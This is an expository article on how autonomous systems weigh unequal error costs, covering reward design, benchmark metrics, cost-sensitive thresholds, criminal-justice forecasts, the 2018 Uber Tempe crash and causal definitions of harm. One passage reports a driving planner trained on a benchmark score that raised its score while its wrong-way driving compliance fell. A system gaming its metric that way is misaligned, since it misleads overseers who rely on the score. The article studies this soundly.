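# Fairness and Unequal Error Costs in the Objectives and Metrics of Autonomous Systems

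## Objectives, metrics and kinds of error

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars and systems that forecast risks, sort patients or answer questions. Their errors differ in their consequences and in whom they affect, as when a car brakes hard for an empty road or fails to brake for a pedestrian. Designers choose numbers that set how much each error counts, some in the objective the system maximises and others in the metrics people use to judge it afterwards. The study of fairness and unequal error costs examines how much weight those numbers give each error and who bears the consequences.

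### How a system uses an objective function

An objective function is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. In driving, it usually combines several aims. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists safety, goal completion, comfort and rule compliance among the priorities, each with its own terms, such as a penalty for jerky steering or a small bonus for every moment without a collision.

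Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the usual mathematics for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At time *t* the car is in a state *s*ₜ (its position, its speed, the traffic around it), takes an action *a*ₜ and arrives in a new state. A reward function *R* attaches a number to that step, and the numbers add up over the whole drive τ:

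*G*(τ) = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

A policy π is the rule the car uses to choose an action in each state. Its score, *J*(π) = E[*G*(τ)], is the expected total reward over all the drives the policy might produce, and the best policy is the one with the highest *J*. The reward can also be a list with one entry per goal, as Reuel and Ma (2024) describe in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*.

Some systems compute the objective while they drive. The planner generates candidate manoeuvres, predicts the outcome of each, scores the predictions, carries out the best manoeuvre and starts again a fraction of a second later. Other systems use the objective only in training. The car tries actions in simulation, the training program shifts the policy towards those that scored well, and the finished policy then acts without computing a score. The designer's numbers shape the behaviour in both cases,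 but they are much harder to recover from a trained policy.

The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle or 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist or other person without the protection of a vehicle body. Without the smaller terms for speed and progress, a manoeuvre with a 90% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of hitting a car is worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 10 = 21.5 points. The same odds with a cyclist in place of the car give 21.0, so the manoeuvre that endangers the car scores higher. But if the manoeuvre that endangers the cyclist has a 92% chance of arrival and an 8% chance of a collision, it is worth 21.8 points and scores higher than the one that endangers the car. These collision probabilities would be unacceptable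 on a real road, but the same trade-off occurs with much smaller ones.

Objectives of this kind can rank outcomes in ways their designers would immediately reject. Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions for driving to compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward. The reward earned before a crash can outweigh the collision penalty if the penalty is small enough.

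### Evaluation metrics, and why they diverge from objectives

An evaluation metric is a quantity that people use to judge a system, and it often differs from the objective. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Only three reported the total reward that their trained policies earned, and most compared policies by some other measure.

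A metric and good driving come apart most simply when the metric leaves something out. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied the score of NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests a planner's next four seconds of driving against recorded traffic. In words, the formula is:

score = (no at-fault collision × stays on the drivable area) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

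Every term runs from 0 to 1. The first two multiply the rest, so a planner that leaves the road scores zero, however smoothly it drives. A collision with a static object sets the collision term to 0.5, which halves the score, so the formula already treats some crashes as worse than others. Direction of travel has zero weight, so the formula doesn't penalize driving on the wrong side. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on the scored properties. In each pair, one trajectory ran against the traffic direction, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

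That gap matters more once developers train on the score. The score of ReCogDrive, a planner that first learned by imitating human drivers, rose from 0.863 to 0.905 after reinforcement learning with the score as its reward, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner in the same comparison, NoRD, improved on both measures.

Metrics also differ in the situations they cover. An open-loop test compares a system's plans with recorded driving, so, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, it scores the system in situations that an expert driver got into. In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions determine what it meets next, so a small error can grow. The two kinds of test can rank systems differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by a Waymo team in which open-loop error tracked closed-loop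 failures within one family of designs but not across different designs.

### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

The kinds of error are easy to see in automatic emergency braking, because the system either brakes or doesn't. The US safety standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision in or near the vehicle's path and applies the brakes to avoid or soften it.

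The decision is usually based on continuous measurements. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a braking module built for a simulated driving contest. A camera program finds the nearest obstacle within 1.3 metres of the planned path. The module takes the gap to that obstacle and subtracts 2.5 metres of stopping room and the distance the car closes in 0.4 seconds. It then calculates the deceleration the car would need in the remaining margin, *c*²/2*g* for closing speed *c* and margin *g*, and brakes if the result exceeds 3 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, the margin is 13.5 metres and the required deceleration is 3.7 m/s², so the module brakes. At the same speed and a gap of 25 metres, the required deceleration is 2.7 m/s², so it does not brake yet.

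Either answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts for two braking systems, A and B, over 10,000 encounters each. For each system, a pedestrian is in the path in 100 of those encounters.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: pedestrian in the path, car brakes | 60 | 95 |
| False negative: pedestrian in the path, car does not brake | 40 | 5 |
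| False positive: path clear, car brakes | 20 | 55 |
| True negative: path clear, car does not brake | 9,880 | 9,845 |
| All encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of encounters in which the danger is real, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The false negative rate, also called the miss rate, is the share of pedestrians the car failed to brake for, which is 40% for A and 5% for B. The false positive rate is the share of clear-path encounters in which the car braked, 20 in 9,900 (0.2%) for A and 55 in 9,900 (0.6%) for B. Precision is the share of the car's brakes that were correct, 60 in 80 (75%) for A and 95 in 150 (63%) for B.

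Accuracy is the share of encounters that a system gets right. A and B each make 60 errors, so both are 99.4% accurate. But A misses eight times as many pedestrians as B, and B brakes on a clear road almost three times as often as A. A car with no braking system would score 99.0% on the same encounters, because the road is almost always clear.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so precision measured in tests may not hold on the road. In simulated crossing tests, the brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) responded in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, a miss rate of 24%, and braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, a false positive rate of 1.1%. Across these two groups, 97% of its brakes were justified, but a third of the trials were collisions. If one encounter in a thousand were dangerous and both rates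 stayed the same, the car would make about fifteen false brakes for every justified one. The rates would probably change, since most ordinary encounters are easier to judge than a staged crossing, but for any given pair of rates, precision falls as dangerous encounters become rarer. The number of trials also matters. In the paper's other set of tests, with a braking car ahead, the false positive rate was 22%, but this was based on only 18 trials, 4 of which were false positives.

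Errors are hard to count on real roads. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a system that ran silently for its first 10 million kilometres, logging each moment at which it would have braked. Experts then sorted every logged trigger into valid or false. This gives something close to precision but not a miss rate, because the log doesn't include pedestrians for whom the system never triggered. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) points out that once the brakes are live, the intervention itself makes classification harder. If the car stops and nothing happens, it may have prevented a collision or braked for no reason.

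### How bad an error is, and who bears it

A's errors and B's mostly affect different people. Failing to detect a pedestrian endangers the pedestrian, while braking for no reason jolts the occupants and endangers whoever is following. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), warns in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that unwarranted hard braking could cause rear-end crashes.

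The contest entry by Hiratsuka and colleagues shows the shift in simulation. Adding an emergency brake to their driving system cut the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11 out of 150. In the first set of runs, however, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. A scene scores zero if the car has an at-fault collision, but a car hit from behind only stops earning further credit for progress, so the mean score still rose, from 0.517 to 0.599. Hiratsuka and colleagues point out the rear-end hazard and note that the gain may be smaller elsewhere because they tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes.

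Comparing A with B therefore raises two separate questions. The first is how many false brakes are as bad as one missed pedestrian. This number, the cost ratio, determines how readily a system should brake. The second is whom the errors affect, which the cost ratio does not settle. If all 40 of the pedestrians whom system A misses were wheelchair users, the figures in the table would be the same, and someone would have to count the errors for each group to see the pattern.

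Errors in the same row of the table can also differ in severity. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades errors by the manoeuvre they would require. In one recorded scene, the perception system missed a vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², the measure's upper limit, but a gentle lane change would have been enough. A phantom object in the same scene would have required only moderate braking in any one frame, but it lasted long enough that the braking would have reduced the car's speed by 17.5 m/s.

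### Risk and the Pareto frontier

Error counts leave out how likely an error is to hurt someone and how badly. Risk includes both, because it is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm. If a false brake has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a rear-end collision, and the collision does harm of size 5 on some scale, the risk to the driver behind is 0.05. A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm of size 50 gives the same risk. This definition therefore treats a fairly common injury and a rare, much more serious one as equal, which is convenient for calculation but is also a substantive choice.

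An objective that averages over outcomes implies a tolerance for risk, even if nobody intended one, and Knox and colleagues found a way to measure it. If staying parked scores 0, a successful trip 1 and a crash −9, then driving and staying parked score the same when 90% of trips succeed. This objective therefore scores driving above staying parked for any car that crashes less than once in ten trips. They applied this test to the nine published reward functions, one of which was written for a racing game. Even the strictest scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk Americans aged 16 or 17, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate.

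Some options can be compared without multiplying or adding anything. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Consider a graph of four braking systems, with missed pedestrians per 10,000 encounters on the horizontal axis and false brakes on the vertical axis, so that lower is better on both. Systems A and B from the table are at (40, 20) and (5, 55), and two further systems, C and D, are at (20, 30) and (25, 60). B and C both dominate D because they make fewer errors of both types. None of A, B and C dominates another, because the systems that miss fewer pedestrians brake falsely more often. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates.

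Nobody has a reason to choose D on these two objectives, however heavily they weigh false braking. If price is added as a third objective, D may return to the frontier if it is the cheapest. Choosing among A, B and C requires a judgement about how much each error matters. Designers make such judgements in small engineering details. Hiratsuka and colleagues reduced false braking by narrowing the strip of road that their braking system monitors. Of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in one run, six involved obstacles about two metres to the side, which entered the strip too late or not at all.

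### A weighting becomes a standing policy

A driver who brakes for a shadow makes one mistake, but when a designer sets the point at which a braking system acts, every car with that software repeats the choice at every encounter until someone changes it. The designer is therefore making a tradeoff that no driver weighs. Over ten million encounters at the rates in the table, installing B instead of A means 35,000 fewer missed pedestrians and 35,000 more false brakes.

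The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary pledge to put automatic braking on nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The federal standard will go further by limiting drivers' control over the system. With a few exceptions, such as police vehicles and towing, manufacturers may not give drivers a control that reduces its performance below the required level, and the system must return to its default setting each time the driver starts the car.

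The standard itself weights missed and false braking differently. Its collision tests cover a range of speeds, with vehicles ahead and pedestrians by day and in the dark, and allow no contact. Its false-braking tests cover two scenes, a steel plate in the road and a gap between two stationary cars, and allow extra braking of less than 0.25 g, a quarter of gravitational acceleration. NHTSA describes these two tests as a baseline and leaves manufacturers to deal with other false alarms. The standard currently applies to vehicles built from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying this to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*) and asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

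## How the relative cost of errors sets the point at which a system acts

Most systems that make yes-or-no decisions first estimate a probability. A braking system, for example, might estimate a 30% chance that a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path. The system acts if the estimate is above a threshold, which is simple to calculate once someone has chosen a cost ratio.

### The threshold rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the standard derivation. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C*_FP the cost of a false positive and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A system that acts is wrong only if there is no danger, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. Acting is at least as cheap when

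(1 − *p*) × *C*_FP ≤ *p* × *C*_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*). This gives 0.5 at a ratio of 1:1 and 1/21, or about 0.048, at 20:1, so in the second case the car should brake at a 5% chance of a pedestrian even though the road is probably clear. Among encounters right at that threshold, the car brakes on a clear road twenty times for each time it brakes for a pedestrian.

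The threshold rises above 0.5 when false positives are worse than false negatives. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donated kidneys, which can be offered to patients in the usual order or out of it. If wrongly keeping to the order is treated as twice as bad as wrongly departing from it, the kidney stays in the usual order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least 2/3.

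The next table shows how the errors change with the probability at which a braking system acts. It groups 10,000 invented encounters by the system's estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is present. The estimates are accurate, so 24 of the 40 encounters rated 0.60 involve a pedestrian.

| Estimated probability | Encounters | Pedestrian in the path | Path clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
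| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.06 | 150 | 9 | 141 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 4 | 396 |
| about 0.0002 | 9,280 | 2 | 9,278 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the car brakes in the first two rows, missing 31 pedestrians and braking falsely 21 times. With a threshold of 0.048, it brakes in the first four rows, missing 6 pedestrians and braking falsely 226 times. The total number of errors rises from 52 to 232, so accuracy falls. But if each miss counts as 20 false brakes, the total cost falls from 641 to 346. Braking in the fifth row as well would catch four more pedestrians but add 396 false brakes, raising the total cost to 662.

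Correct decisions can have costs too. A cost matrix lists the cost of each of the four outcomes, and the threshold depends on how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one in each true state. Suppose that any braking costs 1, justified or not, and failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 20. Failing to brake for a pedestrian then costs 19 more than braking, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05.

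Elkan warns that all four entries in a cost matrix must be measured from the same baseline. In a well-known German loan dataset, the matrix assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash either way. This inconsistency doesn't change the threshold for refusing a loan, but it distorts comparisons of total cost between groups of customers.

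### Why default settings mean 1:1

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that most classification algorithms try to minimise the error rate, which counts every error equally. The software usually acts at a probability of 0.5, as scikit-learn's documentation explains in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. By the threshold rule, 0.5 is right only if both kinds of error cost the same, so a developer who keeps this default without considering costs is implicitly using a cost ratio of 1:1.

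When the danger is rare, this default can produce a system that almost never acts. Ling and Sheng point out that such a system isn't malfunctioning, because predicting "negative" every time is often hard to beat when only 1% of cases are positive and both kinds of error cost the same.

Evaluation also usually treats both kinds of error as equally costly. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that ranking systems by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by total cost when false positives and false negatives cost the same. With the help of a language model, they reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, with a share of more than half.

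Changing the default threshold can greatly reduce the total cost of errors. In scikit-learn's example, which uses the German loan data, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. Choosing the threshold to suit those costs cut the total cost on test data from 232 to 134, with the same kind of model and the same training data.

### Ways to build costs into a system

The simplest method is to move the threshold, which leaves the trained model unchanged, but a developer can also change the training data. Elkan proved that a learner with a fixed threshold of 0.5 will behave as if its threshold were lower if the developer multiplies the number of negative examples by *C*_FP/*C*_FN. At a cost ratio of 20:1, a developer with 100 pedestrian examples and 9,900 clear-road examples would keep all the pedestrian examples and 495 of the clear-road ones. If a situation originally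 had one pedestrian example for every twenty clear-road examples, it now has equal numbers of each, so the learner estimates the probability of a pedestrian as 0.5. Giving each clear-road example a weight of 1/20 has the same effect without discarding data.

Weights can also differ from case to case. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each training example a weight of 1 + *λc*, where *c* is the cost of that failure and *λ* sets how much the cost affects the weight. A third method builds the cost matrix into the algorithm. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, can choose each question by how much it reduces the expected cost instead of how well it separates the classes.

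These methods are equivalent in theory, but experiments mostly favour moving the threshold. Elkan recommended it in 2001, arguing that rebalancing the data had little effect on the standard methods of the time. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that weighted training can do harm. They trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, either with a weight of 99:1 on pneumonia or without weights, adjusting the predicted probabilities afterwards in the unweighted case. The adjusted model had a weighted loss of 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 of the model trained to minimise that loss.

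Their explanation is that heavy weights push nearly every prediction towards pneumonia, so learning to tell one X-ray from another barely reduces the loss. The effect on final decisions was smaller than the effect on the loss, and there was none for two of the other conditions they tested. Weighted training still beat unweighted training with no adjustment, so costs have to be accounted for somewhere. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) adds that the classical weight, which is based on how common each class is, is not the best one for very large models.

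Braking systems often have thresholds in physical units or on a sensor score, which their developers set by trial. Hiratsuka and colleagues began with a wider monitored strip and a lower braking trigger than in their final design. That version braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also braked falsely in 29 of 46 runs without a collision, mostly because of cars parked at the kerb. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to confirm obstacles found by radar. A threshold of 0.080 best balanced the rates of missed and false obstacles, but the developers chose 0.025, which confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles and let through more false ones. Neither team started from a stated cost ratio, though each setting implies one.

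### Two forecasts from criminal justice

Philadelphia's probation and parole department provides an early example of an explicit ratio for weighing two kinds of error. In work published in 2009, Richard Berk and colleagues forecast which people under its supervision would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, so that the department could supervise them more closely and provide more services. The administrators thought failing to identify one of these people was far worse than giving someone the extra supervision and services unnecessarily. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they settled on a ratio of about 10 to 1.

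The forecast used a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of past cases. The researchers incorporated the ratio by changing the mix of cases in those samples. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, the forest correctly classified 93% of the people who did not go on to face such a charge and 43% of those who did. Logistic regression, a more traditional statistical method, correctly classified 99% of the first group and under 1% of the second.

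Only about 1.1% of the people in the data faced a charge, and the logistic regression flagged only 2 people out of 30,000. A threshold of 0.5 flags very few people when almost everyone's risk is far below one half. Part of the gap between the two methods therefore probably comes from the cost ratio and not from the forest.

The 10:1 ratio also meant something different here than in the threshold rule. The researchers adjusted the forest until it made about ten false positives for every false negative, and it ended with 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives. The threshold rule doesn't set the overall ratio of the two error counts. At 10:1 it requires a risk of at least 1 in 11, or 9%, before flagging anyone, but only 7% of the people the forest flagged (137 of 1,901) were charged. If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative 10, the forest's errors cost 3,614, whereas flagging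 nobody would have cost 3,220. The forest becomes the better choice only if a missed case is at least about 13 times as bad as a false positive. The administrators might have accepted that figure, since they thought the extra services could be worthwhile anyway. The same department later used a ratio of 2.6:1 in a tool that sorted people into three risk classes, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013).

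Berk, Bleich and colleagues (2018) weighted the errors the other way in *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court*. They forecast which defendants would miss a court date if released before trial. A false positive could jail someone who would have come to court, and the area was short of jail space, so they provisionally counted a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative. This raises the threshold to 0.67.

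On 500 test cases, logistic regression with that threshold identified only 6 of the 198 people who failed to appear, and wrongly flagged 2 who did appear. A more flexible method identified almost a third of those who failed to appear, with 57 false positives and 141 false negatives. Berk and colleagues preferred the second method, partly because its errors came close to their target of two false negatives for each false positive. But under their own cost ratio, which counts a false positive as twice as costly as a false negative, its errors cost 2 × 57 + 141 = 255, against 2 × 2 + 192 = 196 for the logistic regression. The same cost ratio can therefore favour different systems, depending on whether a developer uses it to add up the costs of errors or to set a target for the ratio of false negatives to false positives.

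### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Engineers can also decide how much weight a system gives an error without writing down a ratio. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the system did.

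Uber's system classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

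If the danger remained after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Its designers had not provided for full braking just to make a crash less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
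| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted no conflict |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, could no longer steer around her, and began action suppression |
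| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended action suppression, sounded the alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

Action suppression delayed braking by a second in every real emergency to reduce false stops. False stops were a reasonable concern, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, although it is unclear from these figures how many followed unnecessary braking. But the trade-off relied on the operator, who got no alert when suppression began and was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

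The system's braking limits mattered as well as the one-second wait. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. By a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes, the car would still have reached her at over 30 mph if it had braked immediately within those limits. If braking could have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the car would have reached her at a little over 20 mph.

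Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency brake while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the emergency brake active, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

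The system predicted no conflict in the first four seconds after it detected the pedestrian, so no cost ratio would have made it brake during that time. It discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

After the crash, Uber changed both the software's estimates and the weight it gave to different errors. The new software kept the tracking history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it, let the system brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking system enabled. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it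 was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

### When two cost figures are not enough

The threshold rule assumes that every miss costs the same and every false alarm costs the same. Elkan gives a counterexample from credit cards, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Suppose the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one and earns 2% on each legitimate payment it approves. It should then refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The right threshold for braking also depends on the circumstances, including the car's speed and how closely another vehicle is following.

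Taking severity into account can change how good a system looks. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, weighted each error by the cost of that case and divided the sum by the total cost of getting every case wrong. One model for detecting toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a cost-weighted error of 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that human raters had disagreed about. The measure depends on the assumption that errors matter less when raters disagree, which may not hold for a comment that seriously hurts a few people. Using such costs in training gave inconsistent benefits.

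*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* scores false activations of emergency braking by their severity in simulation instead of just counting them. By contrast, Uber's rule against braking to make a crash slower and less severe treated all collisions as if they were equally bad.

The cost of an error also depends on timing. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop. If a possible pedestrian is 60 metres away, the car can spend half a second gathering more evidence and still stop in time, so waiting does almost no harm. At 30 metres, the same half-second means hitting the pedestrian at about 11 m/s. A cost matrix with only "brake" and "don't brake" has no entry for waiting. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a brake that acts only after several consecutive scans agree. This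 helps keep false alarms rare, but in crossing tests the brake missed many avoidable collisions. Its designers accept this because they intend it as a last-resort backup to the main driving system.

Finally, the rule needs accurate probabilities. A system is calibrated if, among all the cases it rates at 5%, about 5% turn out to be positive. Training on artificially balanced data upsets this calibration. If half the training examples contain a pedestrian but only 1% of real encounters do, an estimate of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 8%, and an estimate of 80% to about 4%. At a cost ratio of 20:1, the car should brake in the first case but not in the second, although both estimates are high. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the estimates, which works if only the base rate has changed.

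Developers can also search for the threshold with the lowest total cost on data held back from training. This only requires the system to rank cases in the right order. In scikit-learn's loan example, the costs imply a threshold of 1/6, or about 0.17, but the search found the lowest cost at 0.02. The gap suggests that the model's low estimates were too low, though it may be partly due to chance because the dataset has only 1,000 loans.

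A threshold chosen this way can still fail when conditions change. The camera check in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* used the same threshold by day and in the evening. It confirmed nearly every real obstacle at both times, but correct confirmations fell from about 77% of the total by day to 27% in the evening, when street lights and reflections produced false signals.

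## How harm is defined and measured

The cost assigned to an error usually reflects how bad the outcome is, regardless of how much the system contributed to it. A patient who dies of a disease and a patient who dies of the treatment each count as one death. Harm is a narrower concept. A system harms people when it leaves them worse off than they would have been under some baseline, such as no action. If it leaves them with a problem they already had, it has failed to benefit them rather than harmed them, though its score can be just as low.

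### Two treatments with the same score

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments therefore score the same on an objective that counts survivors.

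Out of every 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died untreated and kills none who would have lived. Treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have recovered untreated, which is half of all the patients it kills. The two treatments therefore have the same survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

### The counterfactual comparative account

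The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. To turn this into a number, Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine the outcome from the action and from background factors such as an allergy. The analyst keeps the background factors as they were, replaces the action with a default action and recalculates the outcome. The harm is

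*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_ā = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the action, *x* the circumstances, *y* the actual outcome, *ā* the default action and *U* the affected person's utility. The sum is over every outcome *y*′ that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a patient's death after treatment 2 is a harm of 0.5 compared with no treatment, because half of such patients would have recovered.

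Taking the maximum with zero stops gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2).

A system that maximises ordinary expected utility will therefore accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for almost any utility function that depends on outcomes, there are conditions under which a strictly harmful action maximises expected utility. In such cases, the less harmful action must have the same expected utility, as with the two treatments.

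Another theorem covers every objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including rewards that a system learns from human feedback. Under these objectives, the chosen action can have both less expected benefit and more expected harm than an alternative. In one example, a rule for choosing drug doses penalises variable results. If the results of untreated patients become very variable, the rule selects a dose with less expected improvement and more expected harm than the dose with the best average result. The theorems prove that such conditions exist for each objective, but not that a system is likely to encounter them.

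### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing they compare the outcome to. In their examples, this level is often what the person could reasonably expect. They say an act harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and choosing the act over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

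Their test of causation is broader than checking whether the outcome would have been different without the act, because the analyst can also hold other facts as they actually were while changing the act.

The two accounts differ on a case in which an automated car on a highway detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. The rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. His injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing. Beckers and colleagues set Bob's utility at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and as low as 0 if it hits the other vehicle.

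With "do nothing" as the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5. Under the rival definition, with a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob. The steering counts as a cause of his injury because he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered but had still not hit the stationary vehicle.

Beckers and colleagues add a category of strict harm, which excludes this case because the real alternative was worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm to Bob was justified. Bob replies that he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as an option, the harm is strict.

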